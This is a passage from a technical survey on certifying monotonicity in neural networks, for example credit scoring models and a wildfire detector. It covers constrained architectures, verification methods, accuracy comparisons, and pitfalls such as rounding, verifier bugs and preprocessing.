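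Refaeli and colleagues also state the full property, which compares every pair of brightness levels in the range. A verifier could check it by searching over two brightnesses s₁ ≤ s₂ instead of one. If the detector is piecewise linear, ExactLine could instead compute every segment of c, and the tester would only have to check that c doesn't decrease on any segment.

The query has no tolerance, so even a tiny drop in confidence counts as a failure. The system raises an alert when confidence exceeds a threshold, and a drop changes that decision only if it crosses the threshold. Some of the 877 refutations may therefore not correspond to missed fires. Refaeli and colleagues use the counterexamples to identify the backgrounds and fire patterns that cause failures, then collect more data of that kind and retrain the detector.

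### Queries around a given input in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Collins Aerospace tried formal verification on a network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings, for use in maintenance on the ground. According to Cofer (2023), they verified the network's monotonicity, stability and robustness. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* concludes that formal verification tools need further development to handle larger machine-learning models.

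The same application appears as a benchmark in an annual competition for neural network verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes three networks with roughly 60,000 to 262,000 parameters and 400 to 800 inputs. The monotonicity queries start from a given point in the test data and cover shifts of 5% to 20%. Seven verifiers solved all 62 queries, proving 45 and refuting 17. These results show that current tools can settle queries around one input for networks far larger than those in the COMET experiments. The totals also include robustness and output-range queries, so they don't show how many of the networks' monotonicity requirements held.

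The 2026 competition also included a new monotonicity benchmark with 50 queries on networks that help aircraft avoid collisions. It uses VNN-LIB 2.0, a newer query format in which one property can refer to several inputs and networks, so a tester can state the comparison between two inputs directly, without first building it into a larger network.

### What a set of certificates covers

A certificate for one applicant covers only comparisons with that applicant, but a lender that checks every application can be sure that no two applicants who passed form a counterexample pair, even if the network as a whole is not monotonic. Suppose applicants A and B both pass Liu and colleagues' check, and A's values are at least as large as B's in every monotone feature and equal in the rest. A's certificate then guarantees that B does not score higher than A.

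These certificates cover only the applicants tested, so the tester needs sampling statistics to draw conclusions about others. If 1,000 applicants drawn independently from the lender's population all pass, then with 95% confidence at most about 0.3% of that population would fail. For the wildfire detector, 877 failures in 2,011 queries would give a 95% interval of about 41% to 46% if the image pairs were independent. But backgrounds from the same flight are likely to resemble each other, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. The interval also applies to simulated fires, and real ones may differ.

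Searching from each sampled input can find more violations than checking a slope or a random pair. The following table gives the chance that one uniformly random sample reveals a violation in the small network f and in the network h with the steep drop.

| What one sample consists of | Network f | Network h |
|---|---|---|
| Slope at one point | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Outputs at two random values of x | 0.05% | about 50% |
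| Search over all smaller values of x | 0.5% | about 50% |
| Search over all smaller and larger values of x | 0.75% | 100% |

Searching in both directions works better than checking slopes or random pairs on both networks. For f, it takes 398 random applicants to have a 95% chance of finding a violation, compared with 598 slopes or 5,990 random pairs. Each search takes more computation than checking a slope or a pair, but on a network this small it uses only a few runs of ExactLine per applicant.

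## Networks built or trained to be easy to certify

The methods described so far take a trained network as it is. A developer who knows that a network must pass a monotonicity check can also choose a design or training procedure that makes monotonicity easy to prove.

### Reading the signs of the weights

The fastest proof of monotonicity uses only the signs of the weights. A path runs from an input feature through one unit in each layer to the output, and its product is the product of the weights along it. In a ReLU network, the slope of the output with respect to a feature is the sum of these products over the paths whose units are all active. If no path from a feature required to be monotone has a negative product, the slope in that feature is never negative, so the network is monotonic in it. The argument also covers smooth increasing activations such as the sigmoid, where each unit multiplies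 the path's product by a nonnegative slope instead of by 0 or 1. The result holds for every possible input.

A program can go through the network once, layer by layer, and record for each unit whether a positive path reaches it from a monotone feature and whether a negative path does. A negative weight flips a path's sign. This takes about as much computation as running the network once, because the program does not need to list all the paths.

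For a network of the form W₂·ReLU(W₁x), Liu and colleagues' stated condition for monotonicity is that the matrix W₂W₁ has no negative entries. Taken literally, this is too weak. Each entry adds up the paths through all the hidden units, so a positive path can outweigh a negative one, and the condition must instead hold for each path separately. For example, the network −ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) has the single entry −1 + 2 = 1, but its output falls from 0 to −0.5 as x rises from 0 to 0.5.

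The sign check is sound but incomplete. The repaired network,

f(x, y) = 2·ReLU(x) − 3·ReLU(x + y − 1.9) + 3·ReLU(x + y − 1.8),

has three paths from x, with products 2, −3 and 3. It fails because of the second path, although its slope in x is never below 2. Networks that Liu and colleagues trained to be monotonic fail too. In the four for which they counted paths, between 28% and 43% had a negative product.

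Whether a network passes depends on how its weights express the function, not only on the function itself. The last two terms of the repaired network form a ramp that rises from 0 to 0.3 as x + y goes from 1.8 to 1.9. A network with one more layer computes the same ramp:

f(x, y) = 2·ReLU(x) + 0.3 − ReLU(0.3 − 3·ReLU(x + y − 1.8)).

The path through the ramp now has the product 1 × (−3) × (−1) = 3, so this version passes.

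### Nonnegative weights

The simplest way to pass the sign check is to forbid negative weights on every path from a monotone feature. According to *DIM* (2025), Archer and Wang proposed this in 1993 for networks with one hidden layer. The training program can store weights of either sign and use their absolute values or squares in the network, so standard training methods still work.

With ReLU units, this restriction excludes many useful functions. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, explain that a ReLU network with only nonnegative weights is always convex, because adding convex functions and applying ReLU to them both preserve convexity. Its slope in a feature therefore never decreases as that feature rises. Such a network cannot represent a score that rises quickly with income and then levels off. It also cannot represent the repaired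 network, whose slope in x along the top edge of the square goes from 2 to 5 and back to 2.

*On the depth of monotone ReLU neural networks and ICNNs* (Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues, 2025) proves that ReLU networks with only nonnegative weights cannot represent even some convex increasing functions. In these networks, raising an input can only turn units on, and each unit that turns on can only add to the slopes, so raising one feature never lowers the slope in another. The maximum of two numbers violates this condition, because its slope in x₂ is 1 while x₂ is larger but drops to 0 once x₁ exceeds x₂. The paper shows that the average error in approximating this function on the unit square stays above a fixed amount, however large the network. A lender that counts only the higher of a couple's two incomes would run into this limit. The paper also constructs functions of n inputs that a network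 of this kind can compute only with n hidden layers, whereas an unrestricted ReLU network can compute any continuous piecewise linear function with two.

One way around the problem is to use units whose output levels off at both ends. *Size and depth of monotone neural networks* (2022) showed that a depth-four network of threshold units, which jump from 0 to 1, can approximate any monotonic function, though it may need many more units than an unrestricted network. In practice, developers use the sigmoid, a smooth version of the threshold. Sartor and colleagues point out that the sigmoid is nearly flat at both ends, so training can stall if the starting weights are badly chosen, and that the network's output is bounded, so it cannot continue a trend beyond the data.

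Sartor and colleagues also proved that a four-layer ReLU network can approximate any monotonic function if its weights are nonpositive instead of nonnegative. In the second version of the repaired network, two negative weights in a row give a positive product, but the ReLU between them acts like −ReLU(−z), which is flat on the right instead of on the left. Combining the two kinds of flatness produces ramps and steps.

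They then let training choose between the two kinds. If v holds the values entering a layer, σ is the activation, and W⁺ and W⁻ hold the positive and negative entries of the weight matrix, the layer computes

W⁺·σ(v) + W⁻·σ(−v) + b.

σ(−v) decreases as v increases, so multiplying it by the negative weights gives an increasing function. Every layer is therefore increasing whatever its weights, so training needs no constraints.

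### Min-max networks, lattices and Lipschitz bounds

A min-max network starts from linear functions with nonnegative weights on the monotone features. It divides them into groups, takes the maximum within each group and then the minimum across groups. Both operations preserve monotonicity. On the unit square, the repaired network is

min( max(2x, 5x + 3y − 5.4), 2x + 0.3 ).

Min-max networks can approximate any monotonic function, but they are hard to train. At any input, a single linear function determines the output, so a training step based on that input adjusts only that function. Smooth versions adjust all the linear functions at each step. *Monotone Optimisation with Learned Projections* (2026), for example, replaces the maximum and minimum with power means, which are still increasing and approach the maximum and minimum as the power grows.

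A lattice is a table of output values at the points of a grid, with interpolation in between. For the unit square, the smallest lattice has one value at each corner. Call them θ₀₀, θ₁₀, θ₀₁ and θ₁₁, with x as the first index. The slope in x is then

(1 − y)·(θ₁₀ − θ₀₀) + y·(θ₁₁ − θ₀₁),

so the lattice is increasing in x exactly when θ₁₀ ≥ θ₀₀ and θ₁₁ ≥ θ₀₁. Training only has to respect these linear inequalities. A coarse table loses detail, however. With the original small network's scores at the four corners (0, 2, 0 and 1.7), interpolation gives 2x − 0.3xy, which is increasing in x and has no trace of the fall near (1, 1).

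The table also grows quickly, because d features need at least 2^d values, or about 268 million for 28 features. Deep lattice networks avoid this by combining many small lattices, each covering a few features, with adjustable curves that each rescale one feature. Even so, the deep lattice network in Liu and colleagues' loan experiment had 29,949 parameters, compared with 8,502 for their own network. According to Tan, companies have used lattice methods in production ranking systems.

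The last design does not constrain signs. It starts from a network g whose slope in each monotone feature is guaranteed to lie between −λ and λ, and adds a linear term:

f(x) = g(x) + λ·(sum of the monotone features).

The slope of f in each of these features is then between 0 and 2λ. The guarantee on g comes from limiting the size of its weight matrices during training. The developer has to choose λ in advance, and the repaired network, whose slope reaches 5, would need a λ of at least 2.5. Sartor and colleagues add that the version by Nolte, Kitouni and Williams relies on very specific activations.

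All these guarantees assume that the software implements the design correctly. Two of the ten LightGBM models that Sharma and Wehrheim trained in a monotone mode still had violations. For designs based on signs, running the sign check on the finished weights is an easy precaution.

### Penalise, verify and repeat

Instead of restricting the design, a developer can train an ordinary network, check it, and train it again if it fails. Liu and colleagues minimise

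prediction error + λ·R(f),

where R(f) is the average over the domain of the sum of max(0, −s)², with s standing for the slope in each monotone feature. They start with λ = 1 and verify the trained network with a MILP solver. If it fails, they multiply λ by 10 and train again. Polo-Molina and colleagues' retraining of their temperature network with LipVor's counterexamples followed the same pattern.

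Liu and colleagues added a small constant b to this penalty to leave a margin above 0, but the formula in their paper, max(b, −s)², would not produce one. It is constant for every slope above −b, so it does nothing to raise slopes between −b and 0, which the original formula does penalise. They presumably meant max(0, b − s)², which would push every slope up to at least b.

Random points do not cover a domain well when it has hundreds of features, so for the Blog Feedback data, Liu and colleagues added a layer that compresses the non-monotone features into 10 numbers.

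One way to verify a deep network is to split it into blocks of two layers and check that each block is increasing in its own inputs, which is enough because a chain of increasing blocks is increasing. The check for each block covers a box that contains every value the earlier blocks can produce.

This layer-by-layer certificate rejects any network in which one block reverses a fall produced by another. The second version of the repaired network is an example. Its first two layers compute 0.3 − 3·ReLU(x + y − 1.8), which falls as x rises, and the next layer turns the fall back into a rise. The first block fails the check, although the whole network is monotonic and even passes the sign check. The reverse also happens. The network

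ReLU(p + ½q) + ReLU(2p + 2q − 3), where p = ReLU(x + y) and q = ReLU(1 − x),

has a negative path from x through q, so it fails the sign check. But on the unit square, p + ½q rises with x and 2p + 2q − 3 stays constant, so each block passes. Since both checks are sound, a tester can try one after the other and accept a network that passes either.

A block can also fail because its box contains combinations of values that the earlier layers never produce. To avoid unnecessary rejections, Liu and colleagues apply the penalty to every block during training. They leave half of the units between blocks unconstrained but cut those units' connections to the monotone features, so the other features can still influence the output in any direction.

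For training, Sivaraman and colleagues' COMET adds counterexamples to the data instead of penalising slopes. In each round, a solver searches below and above every training point for the inputs that violate monotonicity most. Starting from training points keeps these counterexamples closer to real data. They have no known correct output, so COMET assigns them labels. In regression, the training point and its counterexamples are all labelled with the average of the network's predictions for them. In classification, the counterexamples take the training point's label.

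This reduced the number of test points with a counterexample by 62% on average. It also improved predictions, reducing the house price model's error from 14.37 to 11.66 when the model had to be monotonic in crime rate. But counterexamples usually remained, and COMET does not repeat the training until a proof succeeds. It guarantees monotonicity by applying the envelope to each prediction. Alternating penalty training with verification until a proof succeeds lets a bank deploy the network without a solver, but this loop is not guaranteed to end with an accurate network.

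### What monotonicity costs in accuracy

In 2020, Liu and colleagues reported that their networks were more accurate than designs that are monotonic by construction. On the COMPAS data, their networks predicted reoffending correctly 68.8% of the time, compared with 67.9% for deep lattice networks and 67.3% for networks with nonnegative weights. Newer designs have achieved higher accuracy. The most recent in the table, from *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026), replaces the single weight on each connection with an adjustable increasing curve.

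| Method | COMPAS | Loan defaults | Blog Feedback (error) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonnegative weights | 67.3% | 65.1% | 0.168 | Liu and colleagues |
| Min-max network | 67.8% | 64.9% | 0.163 | Liu and colleagues |
| Deep lattice network | 67.9% | 65.1% | 0.161 | Liu and colleagues |
| Penalty and verification | 68.8% | 65.2% | 0.158 | Liu and colleagues |
| Nonnegative weights, sigmoid units | 69.3% | 65.2% | 0.154 | Sartor and colleagues |
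| Lipschitz bound plus linear term | 69.3% | 65.4% | 0.160 | Sartor and colleagues |
| Activation chosen by the sign of the weight | 69.5% | 65.4% | 0.149 | Sartor and colleagues |
| Smooth min-max network | 69.5% | 65.4% | 0.192 | Krasnov and colleagues |
| Increasing curves on connections | 69.6% | 65.5% | 0.154 | Krasnov and colleagues |

Networks with nonnegative weights went from last place on COMPAS to within 0.3 points of the best result. Liu and colleagues gave these networks the same structure as their own, presumably with ReLU units, so the convexity problem probably explains much of the networks' low score. Smoothing also improved the accuracy of min-max networks. On the heart disease data, Sivaraman and colleagues measured 75% accuracy for the original version, while Krasnov and colleagues list 88.5% for a smooth one.

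Most of the differences in the table are too small to rank the methods. Liu and colleagues' COMPAS test set has 1,235 people, so their method's lead of 0.9 points over deep lattice networks amounts to 11 more correct predictions, and a gap of 0.3 points amounts to about four. Drawing a different test set of that size would typically change each accuracy by about 1.3 points. On the loan test set, which has 70,212 records, all the methods are within 0.6 points of each other.

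Liu and colleagues also reported the highest accuracy on a set of chest X-rays, 66.3% against 65.4% for deep lattice networks. However, they retrained the image-processing network along with the rest of their model, which they could not do for the lattice networks. With the image network fixed, their accuracy was 62.3%, the lowest in the comparison.

None of these comparisons includes an unconstrained network, so they do not show how much accuracy is lost by requiring monotonicity. Sivaraman and colleagues did test one on the fuel economy data. It had an error of 9.33, while COMET with its envelope had an error of 8.81 when three features had to be monotonic. The difference is smaller than the variation between splits of the data, so it is not a clear improvement, but there is no sign that requiring monotonicity reduced accuracy.

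### Certifying a simple model around a complex one

*SMiLE* (Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi, 2025) can guarantee a wider class of properties, including monotonicity, robustness and some forms of fairness. These properties limit how far two outputs may differ when their inputs are related in a given way.

A SMiLE network has a large network h of any design, two simple models that set lower and upper limits for each of h's outputs, and a linear function g. The network clips h's outputs to the limits and passes the result to g. To verify a property, a MILP solver searches for a pair of inputs that violates it. The search leaves out h and lets the clipped values be anything between the limits. If the search shows that no such pair exists, the real network satisfies the property. The difficulty of the search depends on the simple models, so h can be any size.

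Training has three phases. The first fits the data and keeps the lower limits below the upper ones. In the second, the solver finds counterexamples and the loss function penalises them, with a weight that rises as long as violations remain. The third stops using the data and changes the network's weights as little as possible until the solver finds no more counterexamples. If time runs out first, the solver still returns an upper bound on the largest violation.

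Francobaldi and colleagues note that ignoring h can enforce more than the property requires. For monotonicity, it enforces far more. Suppose that at some input the limits allow outputs from 1.0 to 1.2. The solver can then assign 1.2 to this input and about 1.0 to a slightly larger one, which counts as a violation. Ruling this out requires the limits to allow only one output at every input. A SMiLE network that passes is therefore the simple model followed by g, and the large network does not affect its predictions.

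The monotonicity experiments with SMiLE used nine synthetic functions with one input, of the form x + α·sin(ωx), and all nine networks were proved monotonic. These results are weak evidence of how SMiLE would perform on real data with many features. SMiLE is more promising for properties with a tolerance, because the range can then be as wide as the tolerance allows. In a robustness test on handwritten digits with the largest disturbance, 90.6% of SMiLE's predictions were both correct and verified, compared with 99.0% for a method designed for robustness. But SMiLE took 0.03 seconds to predict and verify the test images, while the other method took 11.2 seconds.

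### Using monotonicity to verify other properties

Monotonic structure can also make other properties easier to verify. An increasing function on a box has its lowest value at the bottom corner and its highest at the top corner, so two runs of the network give its exact range. Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026), in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, extend this to functions that are not monotonic by building a network as the difference f = g − h of two increasing networks. On a box with bottom corner l and top corner u, every output lies between

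g(l) − h(u) and g(u) − h(l).

The original small network has this form, with g = 2·ReLU(x) and h = 3·ReLU(x + y − 1.9). On the unit square, the formula gives a range from 0 − 0.3 = −0.3 to 2 − 0 = 2. This proves that no applicant can score above 2, even though the network is not monotonic in x. The true range is 0 to 2.

The width of the range depends on how the network divides the function between g and h. For the function 1 − |x − 1| on the interval from 0 to 2, choosing g = x and h = 2·ReLU(x − 1) gives a range from −2 to 2. Choosing g = min(x, 1) and h = ReLU(x − 1) gives a range from −1 to 1. Fingerhut and colleagues prove that the width is always at least the total amount by which the function rises and falls, which is 2 here, so no choice gives a narrower range. They add the width to the training loss so that the network learns a division with a narrow range while it fits the data.

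The following results are for eight-layer networks trained on a function with one input. CROWN and α-CROWN are standard verifiers based on bound propagation.

| Method | Width relative to the sampled range | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Two corners | 1.05 | 0.21 ms |
| Interval bounds | 1.05 | 2.35 ms |
| CROWN | 1.26 | 53.8 ms |
| α-CROWN | 1.002 | 4,330 ms |

Interval bounds give the same range because, in an increasing network, computing them only requires passing the two corners through the layers. The advantage over the other methods depends on depth. In another comparison, the ranges for two-layer networks were on average 5.9 times as wide as the sampled range, while a standard alternative came within 8% of it. Predictions were about as accurate as those of ordinary networks, with R² differing by at most 0.011, but all the tests were on small regression problems.

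A difference of increasing networks, g − h, is not necessarily monotonic, but a developer can make it monotonic in x by leaving x out of h. This excludes few useful functions. If f is increasing in x and its slope in y is never below −C, then f + Cy is increasing in both features, so f can be written as g − h with g = f + Cy and h = Cy. Krasnov and colleagues use a similar split to prove that a monotonic network needs at most twice as many output features as an unrestricted one to separate the same groups of data points. They don't prove that training will find such a network.

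Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, apply the same idea to systems that change over time, such as traffic on a road network. They assume that a larger current state never leads to a smaller next state, and that if a state is unsafe, so is every larger one. To prove that the system stays safe, they train a network that is increasing by construction to act as a barrier. Its value is below a threshold at the starting states and above it at the unsafe ones, and the system can never move from below the threshold to above it. Since the barrier and the system are both increasing, the worst case in any box of states is at a corner, so checking a limited number of corners covers the whole space. They certified a traffic model with 1,000 state variables and an oscillator network with 13,659 this way. The proof holds only if the system is monotonic,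 which they assume from prior knowledge, such as physical laws, and do not verify.

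## From a proof about the network to a claim about the deployed model

A certificate describes a mathematical function over a stated set of inputs. In deployment, a computer evaluates that function with limited precision, other code prepares the inputs, and a decision rule turns the score into an action. Any of these steps can put two applicants in the wrong order, even if the certificate is valid.

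### Rounding and quantisation

Most proofs assume exact real numbers. Computers usually work with floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, and they round after each operation, so the order of operations can change the result. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* that in the common 64-bit format, 10²⁰ + 2020 − 10²⁰ comes to 0, because 10²⁰ + 2020 is rounded back to 10²⁰. Subtracting the large numbers first gives 2020. Many deployed networks also use quantisation, which stores weights or unit outputs in a coarser format to save memory and time.

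Take the repaired network,

f(x, y) = 2·ReLU(x) − 3·ReLU(x + y − 1.9) + 3·ReLU(x + y − 1.8),

whose slope in x is never below 2 on the unit square. Suppose that the deployed version rounds each unit's output to the nearest multiple of 0.04. For two applicants with y = 1, it computes the following:

| | x = 0.91 | x = 0.93 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x), rounded | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| ReLU(x + y − 1.9), rounded | 0 | 0.04 |
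| ReLU(x + y − 1.8), rounded | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Exact score | 2.12 | 2.16 |
| Score from the rounded outputs | 2.20 | 2.08 |

The exact score rises by 0.04, but the deployed score falls by 0.12 because only the unit with the negative weight crosses a rounding boundary between the two inputs. The same problem occurs in an 8-bit format with 255 steps between 0 and 1, where the falls are about 0.012.

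If a network's lowest slope is positive, rounding can reverse the order of two outputs only when the inputs are close together. Let m be the lowest slope and E the most that rounding can change an output. Raising x by δ adds at least mδ to the exact output, and rounding can take away at most 2E, so the computed output cannot fall if δ is at least 2E/m. Steps of that size are safe, but if m is 0, no step is safe. In the coarse version above, E is 0.02 × (2 + 3 + 3) = 0.16, so only steps of 0.16 or more are safe. In 32-bit floating point, E and the smallest safe step are both below 0.000002 for this network. If x stands for incomes of up to 200,000 dollars, recorded in whole dollars, the smallest possible raise is 0.000005, so the order holds for every pair of applicants.

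Networks that pass the sign check don't need this margin, because rounding can make two different numbers equal but never reverses their order. In a network with no negative path from x, every unit that affects the output moves in only one direction as x rises. Rounding after each operation preserves that direction, as long as both runs perform the operations in the same order. The repaired network relies on a +3 cancelling a −3, which rounding can disturb. Its second version, with one more layer, passes the sign check and stays monotonic even with rounding steps of 0.04.

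A verifier could also model the rounding itself, but this may be harder. Wurm cites a result by Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer that verification in fixed-width arithmetic is PSPACE-complete when requirements are stated in terms of individual bits. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of co-NP, and most computer scientists believe it is larger.

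### Errors inside the verifier

The verifier rounds too, so its proof may be wrong even for the exact network. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) looked for such cases in image classifiers using MIPVerify, a complete MILP-based verifier that checks whether any small change to an image can alter the classifier's answer. They darkened an image until the verifier only just accepted it as safe, then used the verifier to find the nearby image closest to changing the answer. They added random changes of up to 0.0000002 to that image's pixels until the running classifier gave a different answer.

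With 64 images and five ways of running the classifier, 82 of 320 attempts succeeded. Of these, 32 used a fast convolution routine for graphics processors, which has larger rounding errors than the alternatives. All these failures lie extremely close to a decision boundary. The equivalent for monotonicity is a network whose lowest slope is almost exactly 0.

Errors can be much larger if someone designs the network to cause them. Consider

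g(x) = x − 2·ReLU(10¹⁷ + x − 10¹⁷)

for x between 0 and 1. In exact arithmetic this is −x, which falls everywhere. A verifier that adds from left to right in 64-bit arithmetic gets 0 for the unit's weighted sum, treats the unit as off and certifies a slope of 1. If the deployed software cancels the two large numbers first, it runs the falling version.

Zombori and colleagues used this trick on MIPVerify with three different solvers. They tried 500 values of one weight with 17 sizes of the large weight, and the verifier gave the wrong answer every time. Weights of 10¹⁷ are easy to notice, so they also built networks that spread the large weight over 20 or 50 layers, and the verifier still failed on more than 90% of these networks. A tiny random change to the weights defeats this attack, but they expect that other attacks exist. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a network, but a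 developer seeking certification could build one deliberately.

Solvers are also designed to accept small errors. A typical MILP solver treats a condition as met if it is off by no more than about a millionth, so it can report a minimum slope of 0 for a network whose true minimum is slightly negative. Requiring a minimum of 0.001 instead leaves room for errors of this size. Jia and Rinard warn that such a margin is no guarantee, because nobody has proved a limit on the solver's total error. They recommend using verifiers that always round in the safe direction, and stating which software and hardware the proofs cover. They also suggest quantising the network so that the verifier and the deployed software compute exactly the same numbers. The verifier then has to check the quantised network, and it would correctly report a violation for the coarse version above.

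Tolerances can also create false counterexamples. If a checker allows the input that should be larger to be up to 0.0001 smaller, even f(x) = x appears to violate monotonicity. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, earlier competitions allowed such a tolerance, so in principle two verifiers could give opposite answers and both count as correct. The 2026 rules require the input to meet its conditions exactly. They still allow an error of 0.0001 in the outputs, but a counterexample that needs this allowance cannot prove another verifier wrong.

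Verifiers also have ordinary software bugs. The competition report lists incorrect results or missing counterexamples for eight of the 13 tools. Agate had 955, partly because of a late bug in its counterexample output. The next highest counts were 94 and 58, and the winner, α,β-CROWN, had one. These counts include both invalid counterexamples, which are easy to detect by running the network, and false proofs, which may go unnoticed. SobolBox reports a property as proved when its search finds only outputs within the limits, and its developer describes these results as "high-confidence but unsound".

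Two of the benchmarks are designed to find such errors. One encodes 100 logical formulas with known answers as ReLU networks, much like Wurm's hardness construction. The other contains counterexamples that standard searches rarely find. Passing these tests makes a verifier more credible but does not prove it correct. Vibecheck, for example, came second in the competition and has no recorded errors. Its developers wrote it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool.

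### Proofs that a second program can check

A verifier that outputs its reasoning as well as its answer needs less trust. The MILP solver's proof for the repaired network has two cases. With the unit with the weight −3 off, the slope in x is at least 2. With it on, the slope is −1 + 3r, where r is the switch of the unit with the weight +3, and the constraints include

x + y − 1.9 ≥ 0,

0.2·r − (x + y − 1.8) ≥ 0.

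Multiplying both by 15 and adding them gives 3r − 1.5 ≥ 0. The slope, −1 + 3r, is therefore at least 0.5.

The proof file only has to list the two cases and the multipliers. A short program can then repeat the additions with exact fractions, without any searching. If the solver made a rounding error or skipped a case, the check fails. The user still has to trust the short program and the translation of the network into constraints, and the proof applies to exact arithmetic, not to the arithmetic the deployed software uses. Proofs for large networks can contain a huge number of cases. The VNN-COMP organisers describe requiring such proofs as a longer-term goal.

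### Preprocessing and derived features

Software converts the answers on an applicant's form into network inputs. Dividing every income by 200,000 preserves the order of incomes. So does capping them at a maximum, although everyone above the cap then gets the same score if their other inputs match. Grouping incomes into bands also preserves order if the band numbers rise with income. But if the software numbers the bands alphabetically, "high" becomes 0, "low" becomes 1 and "medium" becomes 2, and a network that is increasing in this number ranks high earners last among otherwise identical applicants.

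Missing values need a separate rule, because an applicant can gain by hiding a low income even when the network is monotonic. Suppose the software replaces a blank income with the average, x = 0.5. With y = 0.5, an applicant who reports x = 0.2 scores 0.4 on the repaired network, but leaving the field blank raises the score to 1.

Derived features cause a less obvious problem. Suppose a network receives an applicant's annual income and annual debt payments, both in thousands of dollars, and the ratio of debt to income. It computes

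score = 3 + 0.01·income − 0.1·debt + 2·ratio.

The slope in income is 0.01, so the network is monotonic in income. Now an applicant with payments of 20 gets a raise from 40 to 50.

| | Income | Debt | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the raise | 40 | 20 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| After the raise, as in the certificate | 50 | 20 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| After the raise, in reality | 50 | 20 | 0.4 | 2.3 |

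The certificate compares the first row with the second, which describes no possible applicant, because 20 divided by 50 is not 0.5. In reality the ratio falls too, and the score drops. By the chain rule, the full effect of income is

0.01 − 2·debt/income²,

which is negative for this applicant until income reaches about 63. Training could produce such weights because the three features overlap, so the data say little about their separate effects. The opposite can happen as well. A network may fail the check for income alone even though every real raise increases the score.

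One remedy is to require the network to be decreasing in the ratio as well as increasing in income. A raise then helps through both features. Another is to verify the conversion and the network together. Division is not linear, so a MILP solver cannot handle it directly. If the network takes logarithms as inputs, however, the ratio is simple to compute, because

log(ratio) = log(debt) − log(income)

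whenever the debt is positive. A linear layer in front of the network can do this subtraction, much as a linear layer turns brightness into an image in the wildfire study.

In the same study, Refaeli and colleagues could not do this for the sensor's blur, because the manufacturer's formula uses operations that current verifiers do not support. They trained a small network to imitate the formula and used that network in the verification instead. Its errors on test data were smaller than the sensor's noise, but they have not yet verified that it matches the formula closely enough.

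The monotonicity proofs also cover only the second of the system's two networks. The first selects suspicious areas in the infrared images, and the second scores them. If the first network misses a brighter fire, the second never scores it, and the system raises no alarm.

Some developers also change the network to make verification possible. One VNN-COMP benchmark comes from a database system in which one network selects which of several others should process a query. Verifiers could not easily handle this selection step, so the benchmark's designers trained one larger network to replace the whole group, and proofs about that replacement do not apply to the original system.

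### Choosing the domain

A proof covers only inputs that meet its precondition, the term used in *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023). For monotonicity, the precondition is usually a range for each feature. These ranges may exclude some real applicants and include many impossible combinations of feature values. If the income range ends at 200,000 dollars, the certificate covers someone who earns 250,000 only if the software caps income at that limit before passing it to the network.

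Impossible inputs are the main reason to restrict the domain further. If a solver finds a violation for a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment, the violation affects no real applicant, and retraining the network to remove it may take time and reduce accuracy. A tester can add the rule that years of employment cannot exceed age minus 15. This rule is linear, so it is easy to include in a MILP.

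There are also good reasons to certify the whole box. Mistakes and false statements on forms can produce combinations of values that honest applicants never have. Which combinations are plausible also changes over time. In the original small network, the output falls only where x and y are both close to 1. A lender with no such applicants might exclude that corner, then attract some the next year with a new product. A box is also simple to enforce, because the software only has to compare each feature with two limits.

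Removing part of a box can also make a slope check miss pairs of inputs that violate monotonicity. The earlier one-input network h, for example, drops from 1 to 0 between x = 0.5 and x = 0.501 and is flat elsewhere. If a tester excludes that strip because no applicant falls into it, every remaining slope is 0 and the slope check passes, yet an applicant at 0.4 scores 1 and an applicant at 0.6 scores 0. On a domain with gaps, the tester should compare pairs of inputs directly.

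A reasonable compromise is to start with the whole box and exclude only inputs that are impossible by definition, such as a debt ratio that doesn't match the stated debt and income. The deployed software can check the same rules and send any application that breaks them to a person. Excluding inputs because they are rare in past data is riskier, since the software may still accept them.

### From scores to decisions

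If a lender approves everyone whose score meets a fixed threshold, a monotonic score gives monotonic decisions. Raising a monotone feature cannot lower the score, so it cannot turn an approval into a refusal. The wildfire detector also uses a fixed threshold, which its engineers chose to meet a required false-alarm rate.

A threshold that depends on the applicant can break the order. Suppose a lender requires a score of 1.5 from applicants with x below 0.8, and 1.8 from the rest because it offers them larger loans. With y = 0.5, the repaired network gives a score of 1.58 at x = 0.79 and 1.7 at x = 0.85. The lender approves the first applicant and refuses the second. A threshold that changes over time can also break the order. If the lender approves the 100 highest-scoring applicants each day, the order holds within a day but not between days.

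Choosing the option with the highest score is different again, as in the network that allocates radio capacity. Suppose a network scores two loan sizes:

medium = 2x,

high = x + 0.5.

Both scores rise with x. At x = 0.4 the medium-loan score is 0.8 and the high-loan score is 0.9, so the applicant gets the high loan. At x = 0.6 they are 1.2 and 1.1, so the applicant gets only the medium loan. Certifying each score separately cannot detect this drop, because the choice depends on the difference between the scores.

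The tester should therefore certify the differences between scores. If the options are ordered from smallest to largest, and each option's score minus that of the next smaller one never falls as x rises, then the choice never moves to a smaller option. This is because the option chosen at some x scores at least as high as every smaller option, and its lead over each of them never shrinks as x rises, so none can overtake it. With three loan sizes, this takes two ordinary monotonicity checks, each on the difference between two outputs. In the example, high minus medium is 0.5 − x, which falls as x rises, so the check fails.

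The system also needs a fixed rule for ties, such as Wurm's, which always picks the first option in the list. If it broke ties at random, the better-qualified of two applicants with identical scores could get the smaller loan. The condition on differences is sufficient but not necessary, because an option that never wins can violate it without affecting the decision. A simpler design gives each applicant a single monotonic score and uses fixed thresholds to convert it into a loan size.

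### After the weights change

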